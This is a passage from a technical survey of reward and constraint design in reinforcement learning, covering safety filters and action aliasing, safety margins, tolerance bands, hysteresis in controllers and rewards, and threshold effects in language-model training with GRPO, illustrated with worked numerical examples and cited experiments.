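Suppose a robot is touching a wall and its action sets two speeds, s along the wall and v away from it. The filter changes any negative v to 0. The best action is s = 1 and v = 2, but the policy proposes s = 0 and v = −3, so the robot stands still. Changing v from −3 to −2.9 affects neither the robot's motion nor its reward, so training can correct s but not v. The policy settles at s = 1 and v = −3, and the robot slides along the wall instead of moving away from it.

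Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They compared two ways of training with a filter:

- In the first, the filter is part of the environment. The algorithm sees the proposed action and the resulting reward, and its critic has to learn the filter's effect from data.
- In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy. The algorithm calculates how the executed action depends on the proposed one and uses this in each update.

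Both arrangements have the same best achievable return, but aliasing affects them differently. With the filter in the environment, a perfect critic would be flat in the v direction for all v < 0. A real critic tends to smooth the boundary, as the network fitted to a step penalty did in the earlier example, and this may give the policy a nonzero gradient. With the filter in the policy, the derivative with respect to v is exactly zero in that region, however good the critic is. At a corner where two limits meet, a two-dimensional action may get no learning signal.

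Markgraf and colleagues compared putting the filter in the environment with putting it in the policy on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, managing a building's energy use, and steering a point mass past obstacles. With TD3, an algorithm whose policy is deterministic, the two arrangements performed about equally well on the pendulum. On the other three tasks, putting the filter in the environment clearly earned more reward, and several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge. With A2C, whose policy is stochastic and whose critic takes only the state as input, the two arrangements produce identical updates and gave the same results.

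When the filter is in the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract w‖u − u₀‖² from the reward, where u₀ is the proposed action and u is the executed one. In the wall example, the penalty is 9w at v = −3 and 4w at v = −2, so the policy now earns more reward by pushing less hard against the wall. When the filter is in the policy, a designer can add the same penalty to the training objective, but this only moves the proposal to the edge of the permitted actions. Markgraf and colleagues therefore also trained a second critic to predict future penalties, which can move the proposal further inside.

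The second critic worked better for balancing and energy management, while the simpler penalty worked better for steering past obstacles, where the best action often lies at the edge. With the better remedy for each task, TD3 with the filter in the policy matched or beat the penalised version with the filter in the environment, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The reported scores use the best of four values of w, which favours the remedies over the unmodified methods. Even so, every remedy slightly lowered A2C's return on the obstacle task.

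### Drawing only from permitted actions

Another solution is for the policy to choose only among permitted actions, so that no action needs correcting. Suttle, Sharma and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* for a simulated quadcopter that had to fly around an obstacle to a goal. Its actions were horizontal accelerations, so the barrier condition involved the second derivative of h as well as the first.

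At each step, their method works as follows:

1. It finds the largest rectangle of accelerations that fits inside the permitted set.
2. For each direction, the policy draws a number between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, a family of distributions on that interval whose shape the network controls.
3. The method stretches each number to fit the rectangle. If the permitted range is −2 to 0.5, a draw of 0.6 becomes −0.5.

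Different draws now produce different actions, which removes the aliasing. But the rectangle leaves out some permitted actions, possibly including the best one.

Suttle and colleagues trained this policy with PPO and compared it with a normally distributed policy behind a filter. Both stayed safe. The filtered policy reached the goal when there was no obstacle or the obstacle was far away, but failed when the obstacle was directly between the start and the goal. The Beta policy learned to fly around it.

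They suggest that the filtered policy tries to learn the best route as if the obstacle weren't there, and that the filter keeps pushing it off that route. But if the rewards come from the actions the drone actually takes, the filter already affects what the policy learns. Aliasing is another possible explanation, since the result is the same whether the policy pushes harder or more gently against the obstacle.

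The experiment doesn't establish the cause, because the two policies differed in both their distribution and how they stayed within the limit. Testing a Beta policy behind a filter would have separated these effects. Projection doesn't always fail around obstacles. A2C did well on Markgraf and colleagues' obstacle task with an ordinary filter and no penalty. Suttle and colleagues proved that learning converges when a policy draws only from permitted actions, but their proof covers a different algorithm from the one they tested. It also guarantees convergence only to a point where the policy gradient is zero, which may be a local optimum.

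## How much does a safety margin or a tolerance band help?

A designer can also keep the same penalty but set the threshold where it starts short of the limit that matters. The gap between the threshold and the limit is the margin. The agent still stays close to the threshold, but crossing it slightly no longer does any harm.

### Moving the line on the track

In the track example with P = 10 and s = 0.05, the car aimed for 0.852 metres and ended 0.15% of its runs past the 1-metre mark. If the penalty starts at 0.9 metres instead, the best aim also moves back by 10 centimetres, to 0.752 metres. The car still crosses the penalised line in 0.15% of runs, but it passes the real limit of 1 metre in only about 4 runs in 10 million. The expected return falls from 0.84 to 0.74.

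A larger penalty at the real limit could produce the same aim, but P would have to be about 27,500. The car would then incur the penalty in about one run in 3 million, compared with one in 650 with the margin, so it would have almost no examples to learn from.

The benefit depends on how wide the margin is compared with the noise. With s = 0.1, a 10-centimetre margin reduces violations of the real limit from 0.33% to 0.01%, a factor of about 30 instead of 4,000. With a hinge penalty, w = 10 and s = 0.05, the same margin reduces the share of runs in which the car passes the limit from 10% to 0.05%.

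A margin doesn't help if crossing is worth the penalty. It makes crossing slightly more attractive, because the car that stays out gives up another 10 centimetres of track. The step penalty needed to keep the car out rises from about 1.13 to 1.23.

Moving a step penalty also moves the trough behind it, from 1.148 to 1.048 metres in the example with P = 10. A car that starts training at 1.1 metres would have learned to back away from the limit before the move, but now learns to drive on to the end of the track. Keeping a second step at the real limit fixes this, because the car then gains by backing up.

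### How wide should a margin be?

Suppose a robot starts to brake only when its sensors show that it has reached the line. It approaches at speed v, reacts after a delay τ, and brakes at a rate b. Its position measurements have a standard error of σ. To stop before the real limit, it needs a margin of

vτ + v²/(2b) + kσ.

The first term is the distance it covers before braking, the second is its braking distance, and the third allows for measurement error. At 1 metre per second, with a 0.1-second delay and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the first two terms are 10 and 25 centimetres.

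The value of k depends on how often the robot may be wrong. With normally distributed errors, k = 3 fails on 0.13% of measurements, so a robot that waits at the edge of its margin for 1,000 steps, with a new error at each step, has a 74% chance of at least one failure. To reduce that chance to 1%, k must be about 4.3. If σ is 2 centimetres, the third term is then 8.5 centimetres and the whole margin is 44 centimetres.

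A robot needs a larger margin at higher speeds because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The same robot needs 20 centimetres at half a metre per second and 1.3 metres at 2 metres per second. A fixed margin set for the top speed therefore keeps a slow robot much too far from the boundary. A designer can avoid this by calculating the margin from the current speed.

A trained policy may need a smaller margin than the formula gives. If the simulator models delay, braking and slip accurately, the policy learns to brake before the line, and its aim of 0.852 metres already allows for slip. The margin then only has to cover differences between the simulator and the real world. For example, if the real brakes slow the robot at 1.6 metres per second squared instead of 2, it needs another 6 centimetres to stop from 1 metre per second.

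Errors in the assumed noise matter more. If the car trains with 5 centimetres of slip and then encounters 10, it crosses the limit in 7% of runs without a margin and in 0.7% with a 10-centimetre margin.

A margin that is too wide can make the task impossible. If two hazards are 60 centimetres apart, a 10-centimetre margin around each leaves a gap of 40 centimetres, and a 30-centimetre margin closes it. DeCap's training collapsed for a similar reason when its penalty began at half the limit.

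Many designers set the margin at a round number. For robot joints, a common choice is to start the penalty at 90% of the range. *Bridge the Gap* (Stasica, Bick and colleagues, 2025) used this value to train a four-legged robot to walk across a vibrating bridge. The joint penalty had a weight of 10, compared with 2 for following the commanded horizontal speed. (The inequality in the printed formula is reversed, so it would penalise the permitted positions.) The researchers took their basic reward terms from earlier work on walking robots and did not test alternatives to 90%.

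Their formula multiplies both ends of the range by 0.9, which works for a joint that turns from −1 to 1 radian. It would fail for a knee that bends from −2.7 to −0.9 radians, because the upper end would move to −0.81, past the real limit. Shrinking the range by 10% around its midpoint puts the ends at −2.61 and −0.99, both inside the real limits.

### A search that found a margin

In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) investigated why policies trained with a cost limit of zero still enter hazards, as they did in the SB-TRPO experiments, and whether a different cost function would prevent this. Their work also led them to a margin.

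Setting the cost limit below zero adds a margin to the budget instead of to the hazard. In Safety Gym, a limit of −1 stopped CPO's violations but greatly reduced its reward. No policy can meet that limit, because total cost can't be negative, so CPO never gets back to improving the reward. The negative limit made no clear difference to PPO-Lagrangian.

Next, they assigned a cost to every step that brought the robot closer to the nearest hazard, in proportion to the distance moved. CPO soon stopped violating the limit but again lost much of its reward. PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations and still earned a good reward. This cost applies however far away the hazard is, so it discourages a robot from approaching a goal that lies in the same direction.

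He and colleagues then automated the search. The extra cost came from a tiny neural network with 41 parameters, whose only inputs were the robot's distance readings for hazards. The search worked as follows:

1. It created 50 networks with random parameters.
2. For each network, it trained one robot with CPO and another with PPO-Lagrangian, adding the network's output to the ordinary cost.
3. It kept the 10% of networks that led to the fewest real violations. If more than 10% led to none, it kept those with the highest rewards.
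4. It altered the survivors' parameters at random to produce the next 50 networks, and repeated the process.

The search took 54 hours on two graphics cards. The network it selected penalizes positions right next to a hazard and adds little penalty elsewhere, which amounts to a safety margin.

With this extra cost, both algorithms converged to zero violations on the task used for the search, with other tasks and obstacles, and with the Car robot. With the four-legged Doggo, only PPO-Lagrangian converged to zero violations, since CPO never learned the task. The extra cost also reduced the reward in several tests, as a margin on the track does.

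In the training records, neither algorithm brought the combined cost down to its limit of zero. The robots kept entering the margin but stopped entering the hazards. Similarly, the car on the track regularly crosses the line at 0.9 metres but almost never crosses the one at 1 metre.

He and colleagues also tried margins of several sizes that they set by hand. The one they label "3x" eliminated violations too, but with a much lower reward. The search had an advantage because it chose the candidate with the highest reward from many safe ones. The original cost was still needed to eliminate violations. When they trained robots on the searched cost alone, violations fell well below those under the original cost but did not reach zero.

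### The tolerance() function

A margin changes where a penalty starts. A tolerance band sets a range within which the reward does not change at all, and the designer then chooses what happens outside it. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, a set of simulated control tasks, built most of their rewards from one function of this kind, called tolerance(). It has three main settings:

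- The bounds are the two ends of the band. Inside them, the reward is 1.
- The margin is a distance outside the band. If it is zero, the reward drops straight to 0 at the bounds. Otherwise it falls smoothly.
- The value at margin is the reward that remains at that distance.

This margin, unlike a safety margin, extends the rewarded region outwards so that an agent outside the band has a slope to follow.

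The designer also chooses the shape of the curve. For a bell curve, the reward at distance d outside the band is v^((d/m)²), where m is the margin and v is the value at margin. Suppose the car should stop between 0.8 and 0.9 metres, with a margin of 0.2 metres. The table shows the reward under four settings. The value at margin is 0.1 for the bell curve and the long-tailed curve, and 0 for the straight line.

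| Stopping point (metres) | No margin | Bell curve | Straight line | Long tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.03 |

The bell curve has zero slope at the edge of the band, so it has neither a jump nor a kink there. It is also nearly flat at 0.4 metres, where only the long-tailed curve gives the car much extra reward for moving forward. A designer therefore has to consider where the agent starts when choosing the margin and the shape of the curve.

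Because the function always returns a number between 0 and 1, designers can multiply or average several of its outputs and stay in that range. The rewards are never negative, and the standard tasks have no states that end an episode, so an agent can't gain by ending one early.

A tutorial in the *dm_control* paper (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020) shows another way to soften a tolerance band. A simulated creature has to press a button with a force between 5 and 10 units. The simulator divides each control step into 25 substeps, and the reward is the fraction of substeps in which the force is within the band. The reward can therefore rise in 25 small jumps instead of one large one, and a press that stays in the band for 10 substeps earns 0.4.

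Some Control Suite tasks come in two versions, one with a smooth reward and one with a sparse reward. In the cart-pole tasks, a cart moves sideways to control a pole hinged on top. The pole starts near upright in the balancing task and hanging down in the swing-up task. The table gives average scores out of 1,000 after 100 million training steps.

| Algorithm | Balance: smooth | Balance: sparse | Swing-up: smooth | Swing-up: sparse |
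| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A3C | 952 | 857 | 558 | 180 |
| DDPG | 917 | 879 | 522 | 4.5 |
| D4PG | 967 | 1,000 | 846 | 808 |

The two versions score the same movement differently, so small differences between their scores mean little. But DDPG's score of 4.5 means its pole was almost never in the rewarded position. In the balancing task, where the pole starts close to the target, sparse rewards did little harm.

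D4PG, an extension of DDPG, learned the sparse swing-up task nearly as well as the smooth one. It ran 32 simulations at once with different amounts of random exploration, which probably helped it find the band by chance. Both algorithms are old, and their scores also depend on training time. DDPG scored 591 on the sparse swing-up task in a separate comparison after 24 hours of training. The smooth reward helps most when the agent starts far from the band and explores little.

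### Flat bands and set points

Inside a flat band, the other terms in the reward determine where the agent goes. In the Swiss apartment, the ideal plan held the temperature exactly at the limit because that used the least energy. A designer who wants to avoid this can narrow the band or replace it with a set point, a single value at which the reward is highest.

Hagström, Garg and Oliveira (2024), in *Employing Federated Learning for Training Autonomous HVAC Systems*, used a set point for cooling a simulated data centre with two zones. The permitted range was 18 to 27 °C, and they put the target at its midpoint, 22.5 °C, to keep the temperature as far from both edges as possible. The comfort reward for a zone at temperature T is

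exp(−0.2(T − 22.5)²) − 0.1 × (degrees outside the range).

The temperature reward equals 1 at the 22.5 °C target, 0.45 at 24.5 °C and 0.02 at 27 °C. The controller also loses 1 point for every 100 kW of power, so cooling a zone from 24.5 to 22.5 °C increases the total reward if it takes less than 55 kW. If the reward were flat from 18 to 27 °C, this cooling would earn nothing, and the controller would let the zone warm up.

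The real limit has little effect on this reward. The incentive to move towards the target is strongest about 1.6 degrees away from it, where one degree is worth 38 kW. Just past 27 °C, another degree is worth only about 13 kW, and further out about 10 kW. If a controller could save more power than that per degree by letting the zone overheat, it would have no reason to return to the range from there. But that would be a large saving in a building that uses about 100 kW.

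Insulin control allows a more direct comparison. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on ten simulated adults with type 1 diabetes, using the same algorithm and settings with three different rewards. Their "zone reward" is 1 whenever blood glucose is between 100 and 140 mg/dL. The other two rewards each peak at a single glucose value, about 113 mg/dL for one and 139 mg/dL for the other, based on the standard forms of their risk formulas.

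The band lies well inside the clinical target range of 70 to 180, so it includes a margin on both sides. Clinical advice recommends 80 to 140, but Lv and colleagues raised the lower edge to 100 because low glucose is the more urgent danger. The reward also falls faster on that side. It is 0.5 at 70 mg/dL, which is 30 below the band, and 0.89 at 170, which is 30 above it. (These values include a factor of 1/100 that the printed formula seems to lack, since its pieces don't join without it.)

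| Reward | Glucose with the highest reward (mg/dL) | Time between 70 and 180 | Time below 70 | Runs that stayed between 39 and 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zone | 100 to 140 | 83.5% | 0.3% | 100% |
| Kovatchev risk | about 113 | 82.7% | 0.8% | 99.1% |
| Magni risk | about 139 | 76.4% | 0.4% | 100% |

The zone reward did best on both main measures, although it beat the Kovatchev reward by less than one percentage point in time within range. Lv and colleagues attribute the result to the band, which tolerates natural variation in glucose and sensor errors. An agent with a set point has a reason to correct every small deviation, even one that is only measurement noise.

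The positions of the set points may explain as much of the difference as the zone does. Agents trained on the Kovatchev reward, whose target is nearer the lower limit, spent the most time below 70, while those trained on the Magni reward, whose target is nearer the upper limit, spent the least time in range. The rewards also differed in steepness and in their termination penalties. The zone reward's penalties were 20 for very low glucose and 10 for very high glucose, while the others used 15 for both. A cleaner test would compare the zone reward with one that had the same slopes and penalties but a single peak at 120.

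A band is also useful when an agent has many goals. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, trained agents to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that holds hot plasma for fusion research. The agents had to match the plasma's shape, position and current to their targets. The designers set a "good" and a "bad" threshold for each error. The reward is 1 when the error is at or below "good", falls along an S-shaped curve towards "bad", and approaches zero beyond "bad".

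Suppose "good" is an error of 1 centimetre, "bad" is 5 centimetres, and the curve's sharpness is 3. The reward is then 1 at 1 centimetre, 0.37 at 3 and 0.09 at 5. Unlike the bell curve in tolerance(), this curve is steepest at the edge of the band. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to remove the last bit of excess error, but none to reduce the error below 1 centimetre.

The designers combine the separate rewards with a formula that can give most weight to the lowest. If shape scores 1 and current scores 0.2, an ordinary average gives 0.6, but their formula gives 0.21 with its main setting at −5. Once the shape is good enough, the agent can raise its score only by improving the current. If the targets were set points, it could still raise its score a little by perfecting the shape. The designer can require more accuracy by narrowing the range that counts as good, but if the range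 is too narrow, the agent may rarely reach it.

### Penalising jerky flight only above a threshold

A tolerance band can also determine whether an agent learns the task at all. In *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Lan and colleagues (June 2026) trained a drone to pick up objects with a hook, carry them and put them down. The reward included a penalty for changing the commands too quickly, because abrupt commands strain the motors and make the flight less stable.

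The drone has four commands, for thrust and for rotation around three axes. At each step, the penalty subtracts a threshold of 0.12 from the change in each command and sets any negative result to zero. It then multiplies the overall size of what remains by a weight, normally 0.2. This is a hinge penalty that ignores changes of up to 0.12 in either direction.

To test the threshold, Jin and colleagues trained the drone in simulation only to hook an object, with and without the free zone.

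| Weight on command changes | With threshold | Without threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | learned | learned, but unstable late in training |
| 0.2 | learned | failed |
| 2.0 | learned | failed |

Without the threshold, the drone's commands hardly changed from one step to the next. At the two larger weights, it flew smoothly but failed to do the task, much as the heating controllers failed to maintain comfort when energy was weighted too heavily.

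The size of the penalty explains the failure at the largest weight. If all four commands change by 0.12, the overall change is 0.24, and at a weight of 2 the drone loses 0.48 points per step, while it can earn at most 0.6 for hooking. With the threshold, the same movement incurs no penalty. At a weight of 0.2, the loss is only 0.048, but even that may have prevented learning by outweighing the drone's early progress, since at a distance of 2 metres it earns only 0.11 points per step for approaching the handle.

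With a threshold in place, penalty weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gave similar results. Changing the threshold had only a minor effect on the task reward, though lower thresholds made the drone's commands smoother. These tests cover one task, but they address the problem that made penalties hard to tune in earlier examples, which is that a penalty on even the smallest change competes with the task at every step. With a threshold, that competition stops once the agent moves smoothly enough.

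The free zone also affects how the drone behaves. The full reward includes a similar penalty on speeds above 0.8 metres per second. In real flights, the drone averaged 0.803 metres per second with this penalty and 1.097 without it. The 0.803 average includes slow stretches when the drone was hooking or releasing an object, so it must have exceeded the threshold for part of the flight. It spent 30% of the flight above 0.9 metres per second, compared with 75% without the penalty. If 0.9 had been a real safety limit, Jin and colleagues would have needed a lower threshold or a larger penalty weight.

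## Can hysteresis stop rapid switching at a threshold?

A controller that changes its action at a single threshold may switch back and forth when the measured quantity is close to it, which engineers call chattering. Chattering happens from one time step to the next, whereas the swings of a Lagrange multiplier take many training updates. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which uses one threshold for switching on and another for switching off. A designer can also build hysteresis into a reward, where it has a different effect.

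### A thermostat with a noisy sensor

Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on when its sensor reads below 20 °C and off when it reads above. The sensor takes a reading every second, with an independent error of up to 0.2 °C in either direction. When the room is at 20 °C, each reading is equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold, so the heater switches about 30 times a minute. The switching also keeps the room close to 20 °C, so it doesn't stop by itself.

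*Relay Control*, a page from an engineering course, gives the rule with two thresholds. If T is the reading, T* the set point and d the tolerance, the heater is

- on if T ≤ T* − d,
- off if T ≥ T* + d,
- in the same state as before if T is in between.

With d = 0.5 °C, the heater comes on at a reading of 19.5 °C or lower, when the room is at most 19.7 °C. It goes off at a reading of 20.5 °C or higher, when the room is at least 20.3 °C. The room therefore has to warm by at least 0.6 °C before the heater can go off, and noise alone can't switch it. In general, the temperature has to change by at least 2(d − e) between switches, where e is the largest possible error, so d must be greater than e.

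The drawback of hysteresis is that the room temperature can vary more, from 19.3 to 20.7 °C. IEEE's *Bang-bang Control* describes the result as a sawtooth within the band instead of a flat line at the set point. In home heating, d is typically 0.5 to 1 °F, or about 0.3 to 0.6 °C. If the upper threshold protects a safety limit, the designer has to set it below that limit by at least the sensor error.

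*Relay Control* also describes dead time, a period after each switch during which the controller cannot switch again. A dead time of five minutes allows at most 12 switches an hour, however noisy the sensor is. But the controller can't respond to a real change during those five minutes.

Some controllers described as having a "hysteresis band" have only one threshold. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Space Heating*, Nagy, Kazmi and colleagues (2018) simulated a rule that runs a heat pump at full power when the room is more than a set amount below the comfort minimum. By their formula, the pump turns off at the same temperature. It couldn't switch rapidly because the controller made only one decision an hour, which acted as a dead time.

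One model-free learning agent, which could choose among six power levels, kept the room close to the lower comfort limit by supplying some heat almost continuously. A controller with intermediate settings has less need to switch between extremes.

### Policies that can't pick a side

A controller that changes abruptly from passing an obstacle on one side to passing it on the other may switch back and forth where its choice changes. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) showed that trained policies do this even with little measurement noise.

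In their first task, a point moves around a circle towards a target, at up to 1 radian per second in either direction. The reward falls with distance from the target. A policy trained with PPO learned to take the shorter way round, so the direction it chose changed abruptly at the position opposite the target. The researchers started the point there and added noise of magnitude 0.1 to its measured position. After four seconds the point was still near where it started, although at full speed it could have reached the target in 3.1 seconds.

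In the second task, a vehicle moves forward at a constant speed and has to steer around an obstacle. The researchers trained it with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. With the same amount of noise, it passed the obstacle when it started 0.15 units to the left or right of the centre line. When it started on the line, its steering commands kept cancelling each other out and it crashed.

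Neither failure requires a jump in the reward, because the two routes tie on the dividing line, as in Xu's analysis.

Their remedy, Hysteresis-Based RL, trains in two stages:

1. It trains one policy on the whole environment.
2. It finds where that policy changes direction and splits the environment there.
3. It extends each part past the dividing line by running the motion backwards in time. On the circle, half a second of backward motion makes the parts overlap between 0.87π and 1.13π radians.
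4. It continues training a separate copy of the policy on each extended part. On the circle, one copy only has to learn to move clockwise and the other anticlockwise.
5. During operation, a stored variable records which copy is in control. Control passes to the other copy only when the measured position leaves the first copy's part.

This is the thermostat rule with the edges of the overlap as the two thresholds. The second stage should take no more computation than the first, because it starts from a trained policy and neither network has to represent an abrupt change of direction.

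With the same noise, the new controllers reached the target from the positions where PPO had got stuck and DQN had crashed, whichever copy was in control at the start. But they sometimes take a longer route. The shortest route to the target from 1.1π radians is 0.9π, but if the clockwise copy is in control, the point travels 1.1π, which is 22% further.

de Priester and colleagues say that the overlap must be wider than the magnitude of the noise. If a magnitude of 0.1 means errors of up to 0.1 in either direction, however, the readings spread over 0.2, and the overlap has to be wider than that to rule out false switches. The overlap on the circle is about 0.8 radians, which is ample. For the obstacle task, they establish only that it is at least 0.11. The tests also cover just two simple tasks with a few starting points each.

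*Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) proves a stronger result for a hand-designed controller that uses hysteresis to switch between avoiding an obstacle and seeking a goal. The vehicle never hits the obstacle and reaches the goal from every permitted starting point, which no smooth controller can do.

### A filter that looks further ahead

A safety filter can also cause chattering, in which the controller repeatedly drives the robot toward the limit and the filter pushes it back. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) reduced this without hysteresis in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*.

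Their filter uses a model to check that a safe plan exists from wherever an action leads. The standard version looks for the smallest change to the next action only, so it may let a drone fly almost to the limit and then correct it sharply. The new version simulates what the controller would do over the next M steps and minimises

Σ w(j)·‖proposed action − safe action‖², summed over steps j = 0 to M − 1,

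where the weight w(j) = 0.85ʲ makes later corrections count for less. A small correction now can therefore replace a large one later.

The researchers tested it on a Crazyflie, a small drone with four propellers. The controller tried to fly the drone back and forth, 1.5 metres to either side of the centre, while the filter had to keep it within 0.75 metres of the centre. The table gives averages over five flights. The second filter penalises both corrections and changes in the drone's commands.

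| Filter | Rate of change of commands (m/s) | Largest correction (m) | Steps corrected, out of 497 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step | 30.3 | 0.46 | 76 |
| One step, with penalty on changes | 15.9 | 0.44 | 299 |
| Five steps | 13.7 | 0.42 | 175 |
| Ten steps | 6.2 | 0.30 | 194 |

With the ten-step filter, the drone's swings near the limits shrank from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. But the filter intervened more than twice as often and, in simulation, took about 60% longer to compute each action.

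Penalising changes in the commands was less effective than the multi-step filter. In a simulated test with rapid but safe movements, the filter with this penalty also altered the commands even though no limit was near, while the multi-step filter did not change them.

The drone used a conventional linear controller, but the filter also reduced chattering in simulations with PPO and SAC policies. The filter needs a model of the robot and a controller it can simulate, so it cannot work with a human pilot. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did not compare it with hysteresis.

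Another approach is to train the policy not to propose actions that the filter has to correct. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024), by the same team, reports that training with the filter active reduces chattering. Some earlier methods used a step penalty, subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever the filter intervened. The team got its best results from the squared penalty on corrections described earlier.

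In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on a Unitree G1 humanoid. One policy followed a recorded reaching motion into a protected zone around a basketball. As a safety filter repeatedly corrected the motion, the robot thrashed so violently that operators had to stop five of ten trials. They stopped none of the ten trials with a version of the policy that was trained with the filter, given information about the nearest constraint and penalized for corrections. A second type of policy needed no stops with or without this training, so a filter alone doesn't determine how badly a robot chatters.

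In simulation, training the first type of policy with the filter active made its commands less smooth. They changed by 0.26 radians per step, compared with 0.21 after training without the filter. Adding information about the nearest constraint reduced this to 0.20, and adding the penalties reduced it to 0.17. The policy seems to have needed information about where the limit was before it could stop pushing against it.

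### When no switching means no action

Counting switches can be misleading. Subaharan (2026), in *Dynamical Priors as a Training Objective in Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents on the Threshold Hover task, in which a signal jitters around a threshold for a long time before crossing it for good. The agent outputs a probability of acting. One agent used an ordinary policy-gradient method. The other had an extra training term that pulled its probability towards a smoothed version of the signal that rises slowly and falls faster.

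The ordinary agent's probability never crossed 50%, while the other agent's crossed it an average of 2.3 times per episode. The ordinary agent looked stable only because it never committed to acting. In a second task, where the signal drifts upwards, the added term reduced crossings from 5.4 to 1.6.

Subaharan describes the smoothed signal as hysteretic, but the trained agents have no hysteresis of their own. Each network receives only the current signal and has no memory, so the same signal always produces the same probability. The additional term can change which signals lead to action, but the agent still responds to a given signal value the same way whether the signal is rising or falling.

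### Hysteresis in the reward

Suppose the car on the track loses K points per step once it passes 1 metre, and the penalty stops only when the car is back below 0.9 metres. Let x be its position and m a variable that is 1 while the penalty is active. At each step, the car loses K·m, where m is

- 1 if x > 1.0,
- 0 if x < 0.9,
- the same as before if x is in between.

If the car slips to 1.01 metres and then backs up by 2 centimetres per step, it incurs the penalty at 1.01, 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.91 metres. With K = 10, it loses 60 points for this brief crossing, compared with 10 under an ordinary step penalty.

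Hysteresis discourages rapid switching. A car that alternates between 0.99 and 1.01 metres incurs an ordinary step penalty on half its time steps but a hysteretic penalty on all of them, so it no longer gains anything by moving just back inside the limit.

The step at 1 metre still attracts the car, however, and without wheel slip the best position is still at the mark. With a slip of 1 centimetre, almost every overshoot is shorter than 2 centimetres and leads to six penalised steps. The expected return is then roughly

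x − 6K·Φ(z),

which is the earlier formula with 6K in place of P. For K = 10, the best aim moves from 0.965 to 0.961 metres. Crossings become rarer, falling from about 27 to 4 in 100,000 runs, but the car stops only half a centimetre further back, compared with 10 centimetres for the margin in the previous section.

Hysteresis also makes it harder to learn to back out of a violation. Under an ordinary step penalty, a car at 1.01 metres escapes the penalty with one backward move. With hysteresis it needs six, and the first five don't reduce the penalty at all. If five or fewer steps remain in the episode, backing up can't help, so the car does better by continuing forward if that earns reward. Hysteresis adds little to the penalty for a long violation. A car that spends 100 steps past the mark and then backs out loses about 105K instead of 100K.

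The agent also has to observe m. At 0.95 metres, whether the car incurs the penalty depends on where it has been. If the penalty is active on 20% of its visits there, an agent that sees only its position will learn to expect a penalty of 0.2K, when the actual penalty is always either 0 or K. It also can't tell whether to back up or stay. Adding m to the agent's inputs solves this.

Reward machines are a general way to do so. A reward machine is a small set of memory states, with rules for moving between them and a reward for each. The agent observes the current memory state along with everything else. *About Time* (2025) describes a version in which a penalty can build up for as long as the machine stays in a "bad" state, as the car's penalty does.

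No published experiment appears to have compared a penalty with two thresholds to one with a single threshold. The evidence that hysteresis stops chattering is about controllers, not rewards. The closest reward experiment is in *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Sleep Control in Mobile Networks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2026). The agent saves energy by putting a base station's radio units to sleep, subject to limits on dropped data and minimum speed. For each limit, a counter rises when service is worse than required and falls when it is better, and the penalty is proportional to the counter. The penalty therefore continues after the violation ends, but it fades gradually instead of stopping at a second threshold.

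In simulation, the agent with 100-level counters saved the most energy and operated close to the limits. It also switched sleep modes more often than any of the other three agents, including two whose rewards had no memory. An agent with 10-level counters was more cautious and switched less. Levina and colleagues attribute the difference to the longer memory of the 100-level counters. By their formula, though, both counters cover the same range, and the extra levels only add precision. If the rate of dropped data exceeds the limit by four percentage points, the 100-level counter rises by 4% of its range, while the 10-level counter rounds the excess to zero.

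The agents also used a discount factor of 0.2, so the later steps of a lasting penalty added little to the first. At that value, six steps of penalty add up to only 1.25K, compared with 5.9K at 0.99. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a lasting penalty would affect an agent that plans further ahead.

A designer can also penalise the switching itself. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) studies agents that choose among options, which are policies that run for several steps. It subtracts a penalty η from the reward for each switch and shows that this acts as a margin in favour of the current option. For example, if η is 0.3, an agent using option A should switch to B only when B is worth at least 0.3 more, and switch back only when A is worth at least 0.3 more. The reward alone therefore creates two thresholds, 0.6 apart. But the penalty applies only to switching,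 so an agent incurs none for staying beside a limit or beyond it.

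## How do language models respond to thresholds in training?

Developers set thresholds for language models as well as for robots. They limit answer length, convert graded scores to pass or fail, and cap the average harmfulness of a model's answers.

When a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, it usually writes several answers to the same question, and a program or another model scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each score, and makes answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. For example, if one of four answers scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so the first answer gets +0.75 and the others get −0.25. GRPO, a common version of this algorithm, also divides the results by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

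When training compares each answer's score with the average for its group, a threshold can leave the model with nothing to learn from. If every answer in the group falls on the same side of the threshold, they all score the same and every difference from the average is zero. If each answer has a 5% chance of passing and the model writes eight per group, 66% of groups will contain no passing answers.

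### A ramp before the length limit

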